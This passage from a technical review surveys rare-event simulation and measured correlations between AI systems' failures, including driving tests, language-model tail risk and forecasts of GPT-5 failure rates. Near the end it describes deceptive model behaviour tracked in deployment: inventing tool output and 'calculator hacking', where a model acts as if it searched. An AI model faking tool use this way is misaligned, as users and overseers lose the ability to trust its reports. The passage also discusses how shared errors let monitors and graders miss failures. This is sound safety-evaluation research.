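Testers can limit this damage by always drawing some situations at their real frequencies, which is called defensive importance sampling. If they draw a tenth of the situations that way, no weight can exceed 10.

In a simulation with many steps, such as a drive, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Corso and colleagues show that only the disturbances the tester changes enter this product, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a sensor. The rest of the simulator behaves the same under both distributions and cancels out, so the tester can treat it as a black box. However, small differences multiply. If each of 100 steps has a ratio of 1.1, the weight is almost 14,000. (The same kind of weight also lets a tester reuse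 old runs after the mix of tasks has changed.)

### Adaptive proposals and multilevel splitting

The tester in the running example knows which tasks are hard. Without that knowledge, a tester can use the simulator to search for dangerous situations, provided each run has a score for how close it came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars.

In the cross-entropy method, the tester starts with a proposal that has adjustable settings, such as the average wind speed, and draws a batch of situations from it. The tester temporarily counts the most dangerous runs, say the top tenth, as failures, even if nothing went wrong in them. The tester then adjusts the settings to make those runs more likely, taking their weights into account, and draws a new batch. The temporary definition of failure becomes stricter with each batch until it matches the real one. The tester calculates the final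 estimate with the weights described above.

Multilevel splitting needs no such family of proposals. It breaks one small probability into a chain of larger ones. If f is the score, failure means f ≤ 0, and L₁ > L₂ > … > 0 are levels of increasing danger, then

P(f ≤ 0) = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ given f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ 0 given f ≤ last level).

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe a version that chooses the levels as it goes:

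1. Draw N situations at their real frequencies, run the systems and score every run.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the runs, say half, score below it.
3. Discard the safer half and replace it with copies of runs from the more dangerous half.
4. Alter each copy at random, using a rule that keeps it below the level and preserves the real proportions of the situations there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches failure, then multiply the shares together.

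Reaching a probability of 81 in a million by halving takes 13 levels and a final step in which two-thirds of the runs are failures. Reaching one in a million takes only about six more halvings, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 81 times as many runs as it needs for 81 in a million. Norden and colleagues explain that the relative variance of the halving method grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p. This efficiency depends on step 4 working well. If the altered copies stay too close to the originals, thousands of runs may all be variations on a few early ones.

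### One score for two systems

These methods follow a single score, but a joint failure involves two systems. The solution is to give each system a safety margin, which is positive when it works and zero or negative when it fails, and to follow the larger of the two:

m(x) = max(m_A(x), m_B(x)).

When the larger margin is at or below zero, so is the smaller one, and both systems have failed. Take the two perception systems from the copula example, each of which fails if it misjudges a distance by more than two metres. If one is wrong by 2.5 metres and the other by 1.2, their margins are −0.5 and 0.8. The combined margin is 0.8 metres, which is how much further the second system's error would have to grow for a joint failure. (The smaller margin would show instead whether at least one system had failed.)

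In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) tested several samplers on a score of this form, though they did not describe it as a joint failure. They drew two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and counted a failure when the first was at least 3 or at most −3 and the second was at least 3. The probability of failure is 3.6 in a million, and the failures lie in two separate regions. With at most 100,000 runs, multilevel splitting typically came within 13% of the true value. Plain Monte Carlo would usually produce no failures in that many runs.

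If one system's margin is in metres and the other's is in seconds, the larger number may nearly always belong to the same system, and the other system's margin will have little effect on the sampling until late in the search. Rescaling the margins fixes this without changing which runs count as failures. The combined margin also has a kink where the two margins are equal. Sinha and colleagues found that simply pushing situations toward danger made them pile up along that kink, which is fine for finding a failure but distorts an estimate of how often failures occur. Many AI failures, such as an answer that misses a hazard code, have no natural margin because the answer is either right or wrong.

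A tester can avoid the combined score by estimating P(A) and P(B given A) separately and multiplying them. B then has to run only on tasks where A has failed. With plain sampling in the running example, A would still have to attempt 1.2 million tasks, but B would attempt only about 1,200. To reduce A's runs as well, the tester needs another source of A's failures. An overall error of 10% allows an error of about 7% in each factor. Estimating P(A) to within 7% takes 200,000 runs, which produce only 200 failures, but estimating P(B given A) equally well takes about 2,300 failures. Splitting on A's margin alone could supply the rest.

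This works well when A takes little compute to run, and P(B given A) is also useful as a measure of how good a backup B is. But the sampler has to produce every kind of A's failures in the right proportions. When the shared server causes all the failures on easy tasks, it accounts for only a tenth of A's failures. A tester whose sampler missed that tenth would estimate P(B given A) at 9% instead of 18%. Following the combined margin leads more directly to the joint failures, which helps if they differ from most of A's failures.

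### Driving simulations

Developers of automated cars took up these methods because serious accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from road testing. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and others, 2018) proposed estimating the probability of an accident under a model of ordinary traffic. Most testing had used fixed lists of scenarios or searched for any failure at all. Norden and colleagues built on this paper and reused its model of human drivers, which other researchers had checked against recordings of highway traffic.

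One test of the approach used OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had already driven more than 10 million miles. In each simulation, a car running OpenPilot shared a stretch of highway with five other cars for up to ten seconds, in varying weather. The score was the shortest time to collision, and less than 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. About 1 simulation in 10,000 failed, or one failure every 1,250 miles. For events this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with plain Monte Carlo, and an importance sampler trained on the failures that splitting had found reduced it about a hundredfold. For events more common than 1 in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo was better than splitting. The failure rate may be too high for real cars, because most of them also had radar and the simulator did not include it.

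Most of the failures happened in heavy rain or when the sun shone directly into the camera. Logs from a crash in bright sun showed that the perception system, which had seemed to be at fault, had correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning system received this estimate, did not allow enough for the uncertainty, and accelerated into the other car. Norden and colleagues stress that neither system failed catastrophically and that testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

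By a strict definition, then, this crash was not a joint failure. If each component met its own specification, both single failure rates could be zero. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds would then put the joint failure probability at zero too, even though the car crashed. A simulator that runs the components together and scores the outcome for the whole car can find such accidents, which multiplying or bounding the components' failure rates would miss.

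Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues introduced the following year, refines splitting. It replaces the sharp levels with a penalty that grows gradually, uses the slope of the score to move towards more dangerous situations, and trains a neural network to reshape the space of situations so that each stage overlaps more with the next. The table gives the typical error of three methods in ten trials, with the same number of simulations for each method.

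| Test problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal variables | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, safer design | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, riskier design | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing, first driver | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
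| Racing, second driver | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill-climbing task, splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo. The failures occupied a thin, oddly shaped region, and the altered copies did not spread through it properly. A formal proof showed that the neural network controlling the car would always succeed from a standing start, but Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, so the proof no longer applied.

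The racing results are more relevant to joint failures. Two AI drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed badly more than twice as often as the other, and the two failed on different kinds of track. They might therefore seldom fail on the same track, but the researchers tested each driver separately and did not estimate how often both would fail. To estimate this, they would have needed to run both drivers on each track and follow the larger of their two margins.

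*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models two failures on the same hazard. The modeled car is in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going fast, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The rates of moving between these states come from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the perception system may overlook it for a moment, and the driving policy, which decides how the car responds, may then fail to avoid an accident. The model is simple enough to solve numerically without random sampling.

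In one set of calculations, the driving policy was perfect whenever perception noticed the hazard in time, so an accident required both to fail on the same hazard. Perception overlooked 1 hazard in 10,000, and the policy's failure rate after a late detection was at most 0.001. The chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was around 0.01%. When the policy could also fail after timely detection, at a rate of 0.00001, the chance was about 1.2%. In further calculations that allowed the policy to fail after either timely or late detection, changing its failure rate after late detection made almost no difference. Popov and colleagues concluded that the reliability of the driving policy dominates, and that the low risk from simultaneous failures illustrates the value of defence in depth.

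That conclusion depends on numbers they had to assume. They had no data on the policy's failure rate after a late detection, which corresponds to P(B given A), and they describe their perception figures as probably very optimistic. If perception missed 1 hazard in 100 instead, the joint route would contribute about as much risk as the policy's failures after timely detection.

### Failure regions that a sampler misses

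The greatest danger of these methods is an estimate that is much too low but looks precise. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show how this happens in a simple case in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Each situation is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the number is very high or very low. The tester knows only about the high failures, so they choose a normal distribution centred on the upper threshold as the proposal.

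Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is about 1.4 in 1,000, nearly all from numbers below −3. But a proposal centred on 4 produces a number below −3 only about once in a trillion draws, so the tester will see only the high failures and estimate about 3 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low. The high failures have fairly similar weights, so the calculated error is small, and repeating the exercise gives the same answer. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased because a draw below −3 would have a weight of nearly 500 million or more, but no tester will ever see such a draw.

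The same thing happens with standard adaptive methods. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, tested the cross-entropy method on a two-dimensional problem with two main failure regions. The method settled on one region and underestimated the failure probability by 50%, although its estimated relative error was below 1% in some of the tests. Splitting has a similar weakness because all its later runs descend from the early survivors. If none of those survivors was heading towards a particular failure region, the method may never reach it.

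Joint failures are especially prone to this problem because they can have several unrelated causes. If each system can fail in three ways, there are nine combinations to find, and a shared server adds another cause. In the running example with the shared server, a tester who simulated only hard tasks would need just 12,000 runs to get a relative standard error of 10%, but the estimate would be 81 in a million, less than half the true figure.

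Yang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the observed weights cannot show whether a sampler has missed any failures. Roughly equal weights show only that the failures it found are in about the right proportions to each other. Drawing some situations at their real frequencies helps with common causes, but the tester needs enough of these draws to have a good chance of seeing each cause, which again requires the large number of simulations that plain Monte Carlo needs.

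### Settling for an upper bound

Arief and colleagues propose certifiable importance sampling, which estimates an upper bound on the failure probability, instead of the probability itself, to avoid underestimates. They assume that if the system fails in one situation, it also fails in any situation that is more extreme in every respect. For example, if a car fails in a certain amount of rain and glare, they assume it also fails in more of both.

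The tester first simulates a sample of situations and records which ones are safe. The method assumes that any situation milder than a safe one is also safe, so the tester counts those as safe too and treats all the rest as failures. If the assumption holds, this failure region contains every real failure. Its boundary is jagged, so the tester trains a neural network to produce a smoother one, then adjusts the network until it classifies as safe only situations already counted as safe.

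The method next finds the most likely situation in each part of the enlarged region. Because the region's shape is now known, an optimisation program can find all of these points, which is impossible when the system is a black box. The proposal is a mixture of distributions, one centred on each point, so it covers every part of the region. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is an upper bound on the real failure probability, and it gets closer to that probability as the network learns the boundary better.

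The bounds always contained the true value in the two-dimensional problem where the cross-entropy method gave misleading estimates. Arief and colleagues also tested a car following a human driver who speeds up and slows down at random for a minute. They calculated that checking whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million would take about 400 seconds with their method, compared with 3.7 months with plain Monte Carlo. The cross-entropy method gave stable estimates on this task, but they were consistently lower than those from a sampler that used the points found by their method, so they were probably too low.

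An operator needs an upper bound to show that joint failures are rare enough. The assumption also extends to pairs of systems. If making a situation more extreme never turns a failure of A or a failure of B into a success, it never ends a joint failure either. But the same direction must be harder for both systems. If one camera fails in bright light and the other in darkness, no single ordering from mild to extreme works for the pair. For language models, it is hard to see what the ordering would be.

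### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so even a single prompt has a probability of failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability for five open-weight models on 313 prompts that asked for harmful help. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each prompt, it produced something harmful for 1.6% of them. When it answered each prompt 10,000 times, it did so at least once for 74%, so a test with one answer per prompt misses nearly all of these failures.

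Their estimator draws answers from a second model that produces harmful answers more often, and a third model judges each one. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The weight is the answer's probability under the model being tested, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it:

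w(y) = p(y given x) / q(y given x),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. Both models supply their probabilities exactly, so the tester doesn't have to guess them. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for a probability near 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates include the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, the estimate will be at least about 1 in 1,000, however safe the model is. The comparison with brute force is also weak for the rarest failures, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

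Yang and colleagues chose simpler events so that they could check much smaller probabilities. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a short output, whose probability they could calculate accurately by other means. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, an old, tiny model, and probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, their method took about 1,100 samples where plain sampling takes 92 million. The reduction was still about 950-fold after they included the computing needed to prepare the proposal. They required only that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. That would be enough to distinguish the 81-fold inflation in the running example from independence, but not to choose between two copulas whose predictions differ by a factor of five.

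Both studies estimate one model's failure probability on fixed prompts. A tester could use such estimates directly for two models that answer the same prompt without access to each other's output. Once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness left is in each model's own token sampling, so the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities on that prompt. Averaging this product over prompts gives the joint failure probability, as in Littlewood and Miller's model of program versions.

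When Angell and colleagues had another model reword prompts without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.

The tester would therefore need a realistic distribution of prompts, perhaps from replayed user conversations, and a way to sample the dangerous ones more often, with a weight to correct for that oversampling also. The simulated situation would have to include any shared cause, such as a faulty document index. Otherwise the two models' failures would not be independent once the prompt was fixed.

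When one model reads the other's output, as a reviewer does, the tester cannot estimate the two probabilities separately. Each run then needs the weight

w = [p_A(a given x) / q_A(a given x)] × [p_B(b given x, a) / q_B(b given x, a)],

where a is the first model's answer and b is the second model's response to it. Angell and colleagues propose a similar product for conversations between a model and a simulated user, but did not test it. The tester would need token probabilities from both models, which may belong to different companies, and a judge that can recognise a joint failure, such as a bug that the reviewer approved.

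Multiplying the weights also makes them more uneven. Suppose each model alone would need 1,000 samples for an error of 10%, and the two sets of weights vary independently. The combined weight would need about 12,000 samples for the same precision. If the models don't interact, the tester can average each model's results before multiplying, and 2,000 samples from each would be enough.

The closest thing to a test of this is a set of five events in Yang and colleagues' study. Each event required three given tokens to appear in one output, in any order, so the proposal had to cover all six orders. The largest saving in computation was 196-fold, for an event with a probability of 3.7 in a million, but it fell to 11-fold when they included the computation used to prepare the proposal. For the other four events, which were more common, preparing the proposal took more computation than it saved.

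## Experiments that measure how often AI models fail together

Some simulators replace the real systems with simplified stand-ins, and their builders have to specify how strongly the stand-ins' failures are correlated. To measure this correlation in real systems, researchers give two systems the same tasks and count how often both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails. Most of these experiments use tasks that the systems fail more than 10% of the time, because a few thousand tasks are then enough to measure the correlation.

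### Two agents on the same mission

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent worked on a retail or finance task and handed the result to another. The agents had to calculate order totals, apply refund policies or check transactions against limits. Ordinary code scored each agent's work, which avoided mistakes by an AI grader. The first agent was always Mistral Small, an open-weight model from Mistral. The second was another copy of Mistral Small, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 missions for each.

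When both agents were Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

Some of this association could come from bad handovers that made the second agent fail. But in smaller experiments, agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output, and their failures were still strongly associated. So the copies must also struggle with the same missions or make the same mistakes.

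Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association in all three arrangements of agents the researchers tried. Whether the replacement came from Mistral or Google made no consistent difference, although they had predicted that a different vendor would help. As a check, they measured the association between two copies of Mistral Small that stayed in place while a third agent changed. It did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so differences between batches of missions probably don't explain the results.

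Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies (0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions, and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder set).

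*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines why copies of a model fail together, using a test based on the cooperative card game Hanabi. Three copies each had to work out which convention a teammate was following. With Anthropic's Claude models, all three copies were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 3.5 times. A statistical model based only on how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each AI model was predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Difficulty therefore explains most of the association, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but not all of it. For example, when a teammate had received no hint, most copies answered "A", the first convention on the list.

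Using different methods does not guarantee independent failures either. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two older kinds of machine learning on 82,332 records of network traffic. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other compared each record with the five most similar past cases. The two methods misjudged the severity of 19.3% and 19.7% of records, respectively. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their failures were independent. Both methods used the same training data and the same 30 features of each record.

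These two classifiers were part of a system that used disagreement between them as a sign of danger, but 57% of the system's errors occurred when they agreed. A larger random forest was about half a percentage point more accurate, but it raised the correlation between the two classifiers' errors from 0.58 to 0.61 and reduced their disagreement from 15.3% of records to 13.8%. Better classifiers can therefore make this kind of monitor less useful, though the changes here were small.

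### Why the measures rank pairs differently

The two copies of Mistral Small failed together 2.5 times as often as independence predicts, compared with 3.5 times for McDonnell and colleagues' classifiers. But the copies' failures were much more strongly correlated (0.92 against 0.61). This ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger failure rate. That limit is 2.5 for the copies, which almost reach it, and 5.1 for the classifiers.

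The table compares four of Bhardwaj and colleagues' agent pairs. Overlap is the share of missions on which both agents failed, out of those on which at least one failed. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. For the two copies, these odds are about 11.5 to 1 and 1 to 69, respectively.

| First and second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Inflation | Overlap | Correlation | Odds ratio |
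|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, Mistral Small | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 2.5 | 90% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Mistral Small, Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 1.9 | 74% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Mistral Small, Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 2.4 | 79% | 0.82 | 107 |
| Grok 4.5, Mistral Small | 1.7% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 17 | 29% | 0.53 | 1,489 |

Ministral's failures look more independent of Mistral Small's than Gemma's do when measured by overlap and correlation. They look slightly less independent when measured by odds ratio, though that difference is within sampling error. Ministral is a weaker model and failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma. Those extra failures reduce the overlap and correlation, but they don't make Ministral more likely to succeed when Mistral Small fails.

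When Mistral Small failed, Ministral succeeded on 3% of the missions, a second copy of Mistral Small on 8%, and Gemma on 13%. (A real backup might do better, because it would not be working from the failed agent's output.) The pair with Ministral had the highest joint failure rate of these three pairs, even though failures in that pair were less strongly associated than failures of the two copies. Switching models can therefore reduce the dependence between failures but still increase the probability of joint failure if the new model is worse.

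The pair with Grok 4.5, a much stronger model from xAI, has the lowest overlap and the highest odds ratio. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and Mistral Small failed on all 33 and on 80 others. Because Grok never failed alone, the odds ratio would be infinite without a standard correction that adds half a mission to each of the four counts. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing this pair with the others, both for this reason and because the failure rates are so different.

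Anyone building a simulator should therefore ask for the four counts, since all these measures can be calculated from them. A published correlation alone is not enough to calculate the joint failure rate.

### Failing with the same answer

A monitor that compares two systems' answers will detect an error when they give different wrong answers, but will miss it when both give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions for HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models that had answered 12,032 questions for one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

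On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more. The researchers' regression for HELM predicts that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain this, because two good models that both give the correct answer to a question with a wrong key are counted as making the same error.

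These figures describe only the questions that both models got wrong, not how many such questions there were, so they are not joint failure probabilities. Comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal a failure when both give the same wrong answer. To estimate how often this happens, a tester has to multiply the probability that both are wrong by the probability that their wrong answers match. If both are wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they share a wrong answer on 6% of all questions.

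The same problem can affect a simulator that uses a language model to decide what counts as a failure. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same ones. Such a grader would miss some joint failures.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for this by using other models to estimate how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen. It also adjusts for each pair's own error rates. Among 38 models tested on ten benchmarks, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than expected after both adjustments.

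They wanted to know whether the way two models write could predict this. They collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. To remove similarities due only to using the same characters, they repeated the comparison with the bytes in random order and subtracted the part of the result that this explained.

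On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models shared fewer errors when their writing differed more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The excess of shared wrong answers was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. This correlation is too weak to predict how often a particular pair will fail together, but the method could help a tester decide which pairs to test first, and it requires only the models' text.

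### Different models, the same evidence

Models that fail independently when given good information may still fail together when the information is wrong. Tunctürk and colleagues note that agents built on different base models usually share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* simulates panels of three reviewers, so that the effect of changing the models can be compared with the effect of changing the evidence when a fault corrupts one source.

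| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions that a majority approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 97.3% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% |

These numbers come from a simulation, not from measurements of language models. The researchers programmed the faults and chose how likely each one was to mislead a reviewer. They simulated the reviewers as random draws with those probabilities, so the different "models" differed in little more than name. The comparison also left out faults that affect every copy of one model. Including them would make the third row worse than the fourth.

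The researchers prepared 120 tasks to test how often wrong evidence would mislead real models, such as a request to delete a copy of a database when one monitoring tool wrongly reports that nobody is using it. A careful model might reject the request or ask for more evidence, and some models might do this more often than others. Until somebody measures how often models are misled, the builder of a simulator has to assume a probability and try a range of values.

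### Groups of more than two

A statistical model fitted to pairs of AI models can underestimate how often larger groups fail together. Chen gave 67 AI models the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%, and a simpler version with one correlation for all pairs predicted 2.1%. The simpler version was accurate for pairs, but its error grew with the size of the group, and it underestimated the rate for all 67 models by a factor of 2.5. Unlike the Gaussian copula, a copula from another family has tail dependence, but it still underestimated the rate by a factor of 2.

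Chen's explanation is that every model fails a few of the same problems, and correlations between pairs of models do not show how many such problems there are. The estimate is based on only 17 problems, so the factor of 2.5 could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. A wrong answer key could also make models appear to fail together, because it would mark every correct model as wrong. Chen regraded the results once after finding that the original grading program misread the answers of wordy models.

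Chen's first analysis concluded that joint failures were 32 times as common as the copula predicted. Nearly all of that gap came from mistakenly fitting the copula with the ordinary correlation of right and wrong answers, instead of the correlation between the underlying normal variables.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an example in which many copies of one model vote on a ledger transaction. Each copy fails 5.5% of the time, and the correlation between any two copies' failures is 0.12. If the correlation comes entirely from transactions on which every copy fails, even a very large vote will be wrong 0.7% of the time. With other forms of dependence, the same two figures could produce a wrong vote up to 3.1% of the time. The measured failure rate and correlation therefore limit how often the vote can be wrong, but still allow error rates that differ by a factor of more than four.

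Kim and colleagues simulated a group of employers who each use a randomly chosen language model to screen applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' decisions were independent. A rejection is not necessarily an error, but the same calculation applies to the chance that 20 monitors all miss the same attack.

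### From common failures to rare ones

Most of these pairs fail together on more than one task in ten. Safety cases may need estimates for systems that each fail on one task in 100,000. An analyst who applies the measured dependence to such systems has to assume that some property of that dependence stays the same as failures become rarer.

If better versions of Mistral Small and Gemma 3 each failed on one task in 100,000, each would fail on 10,000 tasks in a billion. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.1 tasks in a billion. The next table shows how many joint failures to expect if a given measure keeps its present value.

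| Measure that stays the same | Joint failures per billion tasks |
|---|---|
| Inflation over independence (2.4) | 0.24 |
| Odds ratio (107) | 11 |
| Correlation in a Gaussian copula (0.96) | About 5,000 |
| Correlation between failures (0.82) | 8,200 |
| Overlap (79%) | 8,900 |

All five predictions come from the same 6,000 missions, but the highest is about 37,000 times the lowest. Running more missions at today's failure rates would make each prediction more precise, but it wouldn't show which one to use.

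With Grok, the failure rates were lower, at 1.7% and 5.9%, and the two systems failed together 17 times as often as independence would predict, instead of about 2 times. This inflation therefore does not seem to stay constant, and the first row is probably much too low. But the Grok pair involves different models and a handover, so it isn't a clean test of what happens when the same two systems improve.

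*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* gives the best evidence on rarer failures. AI coding agents wrote its 48 programs to a specification for a missile-defence system, and each program had passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 27 programs never failed, and most of the other 21 failed on a few hundred inputs. Those 21 programs form 210 pairs. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 56 others, the correlation between the two programs' failures was zero or negative, so the failures overlapped no more than expected by chance.

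Most pairs of programs thus failed either on nearly the same inputs or on almost no inputs in common. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. In each of the three programming languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 of the million inputs. If two programs fail only on the same 419 inputs, they fail together about 2,400 times as often as independence predicts, while two programs with different mistakes may never fail together.

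Using different coding tools helped only a little. Of the pairs of failing programs, 65% failed on identical inputs when the same tool had written both, compared with 55% when different tools had. Majority voting by three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419. Voting removed unusual mistakes but not those that most of the voters shared.

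If rare failures of AI agents also come from particular faults, an analyst should estimate the probability that two systems share a fault and how often that fault is triggered, rather than reuse a correlation measured on common failures. The evidence for this comes only from ordinary programs written to one specification. Those programs fail the same way every time they run on the same input. Language models are less consistent, so their failures may be less strongly dependent. Even 419 failures in a million is about 40 times as frequent as one in 100,000.

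A tester can check the most worrying predictions in the last table with only ten real failures of the first system, which take about a million tasks to collect. The tester runs the second system on the same ten inputs. If it succeeds on all of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 26% of the cases where the first system fails. That would rule out the bottom three rows, which imply 50% to 90%. Distinguishing between the top two rows would take about 2,800 failures. The ten failures must be a fair sample of all the first system's failures, and the tester must be able to recreate the conditions, including any shared service that was down at the time.

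### Measurements before and after a change

A simulator for changing conditions must also represent how the dependence between models' failures changes. Chen's study comes closest to testing this directly. Dozens of models answered 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, and for each question at least one model was right. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, all of them got the same 10 wrong (12.7%). Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

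The subject matter stayed the same, so changing the format was enough to create joint failures that did not show up in the original test. Some of the difference is due to guessing, because when dozens of models guess among a few options, at least one will almost certainly be right even if none knows the answer. The grading also changed, from matching letters to a panel of five language models. The result is for a whole group of models, so it does not show how much the dependence between any two of them changed.

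McDonnell and colleagues applied the same two methods to a second problem, predicting whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. The correlation between the classifiers' errors was 0.28, compared with 0.61 for network traffic. This suggests that a correlation measured on one kind of task is a poor guess for another, even when the methods are the same. It doesn't show how a fixed pair of classifiers responds to new conditions, because they trained new classifiers on the hospital data.

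None of these experiments keeps two model versions fixed, counts their four outcomes on ordinary traffic, and counts them again after the traffic has changed. Such an experiment would be simple to design but would need a lot of data. Suppose the second system's chance of failing when the first has failed rises from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 90 failures of the first system before the change and 90 after it. If the first system handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails on one in 1,000, collecting these failures takes about three months before the change and three months after it, with no update to either system.

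## Simulated forecasts checked against real deployments

Forecasts for a single system are easier to test. A developer can forecast the system's failure rates in a simulator, release the system, and count the real failures. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series of chat models. They forecast only the rates of individual failures, but every joint estimate depends on rates like these, so the errors in their forecasts give an idea of how far off a joint estimate could be.

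### Replaying conversations with a new model

The simulator replays real conversations, with the unreleased model writing new replies, and a grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels those replies for 20 kinds of failure. The forecast for each failure is the share of new replies that contain it. After release, the same grader labels real replies using the same instructions.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

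The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study excluded business accounts, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the comparison tests the simulation but not the grader. If the grader missed half of all lies, it would do so both before and after release, so the forecast could still look perfect.

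The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulator more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main results use the new forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

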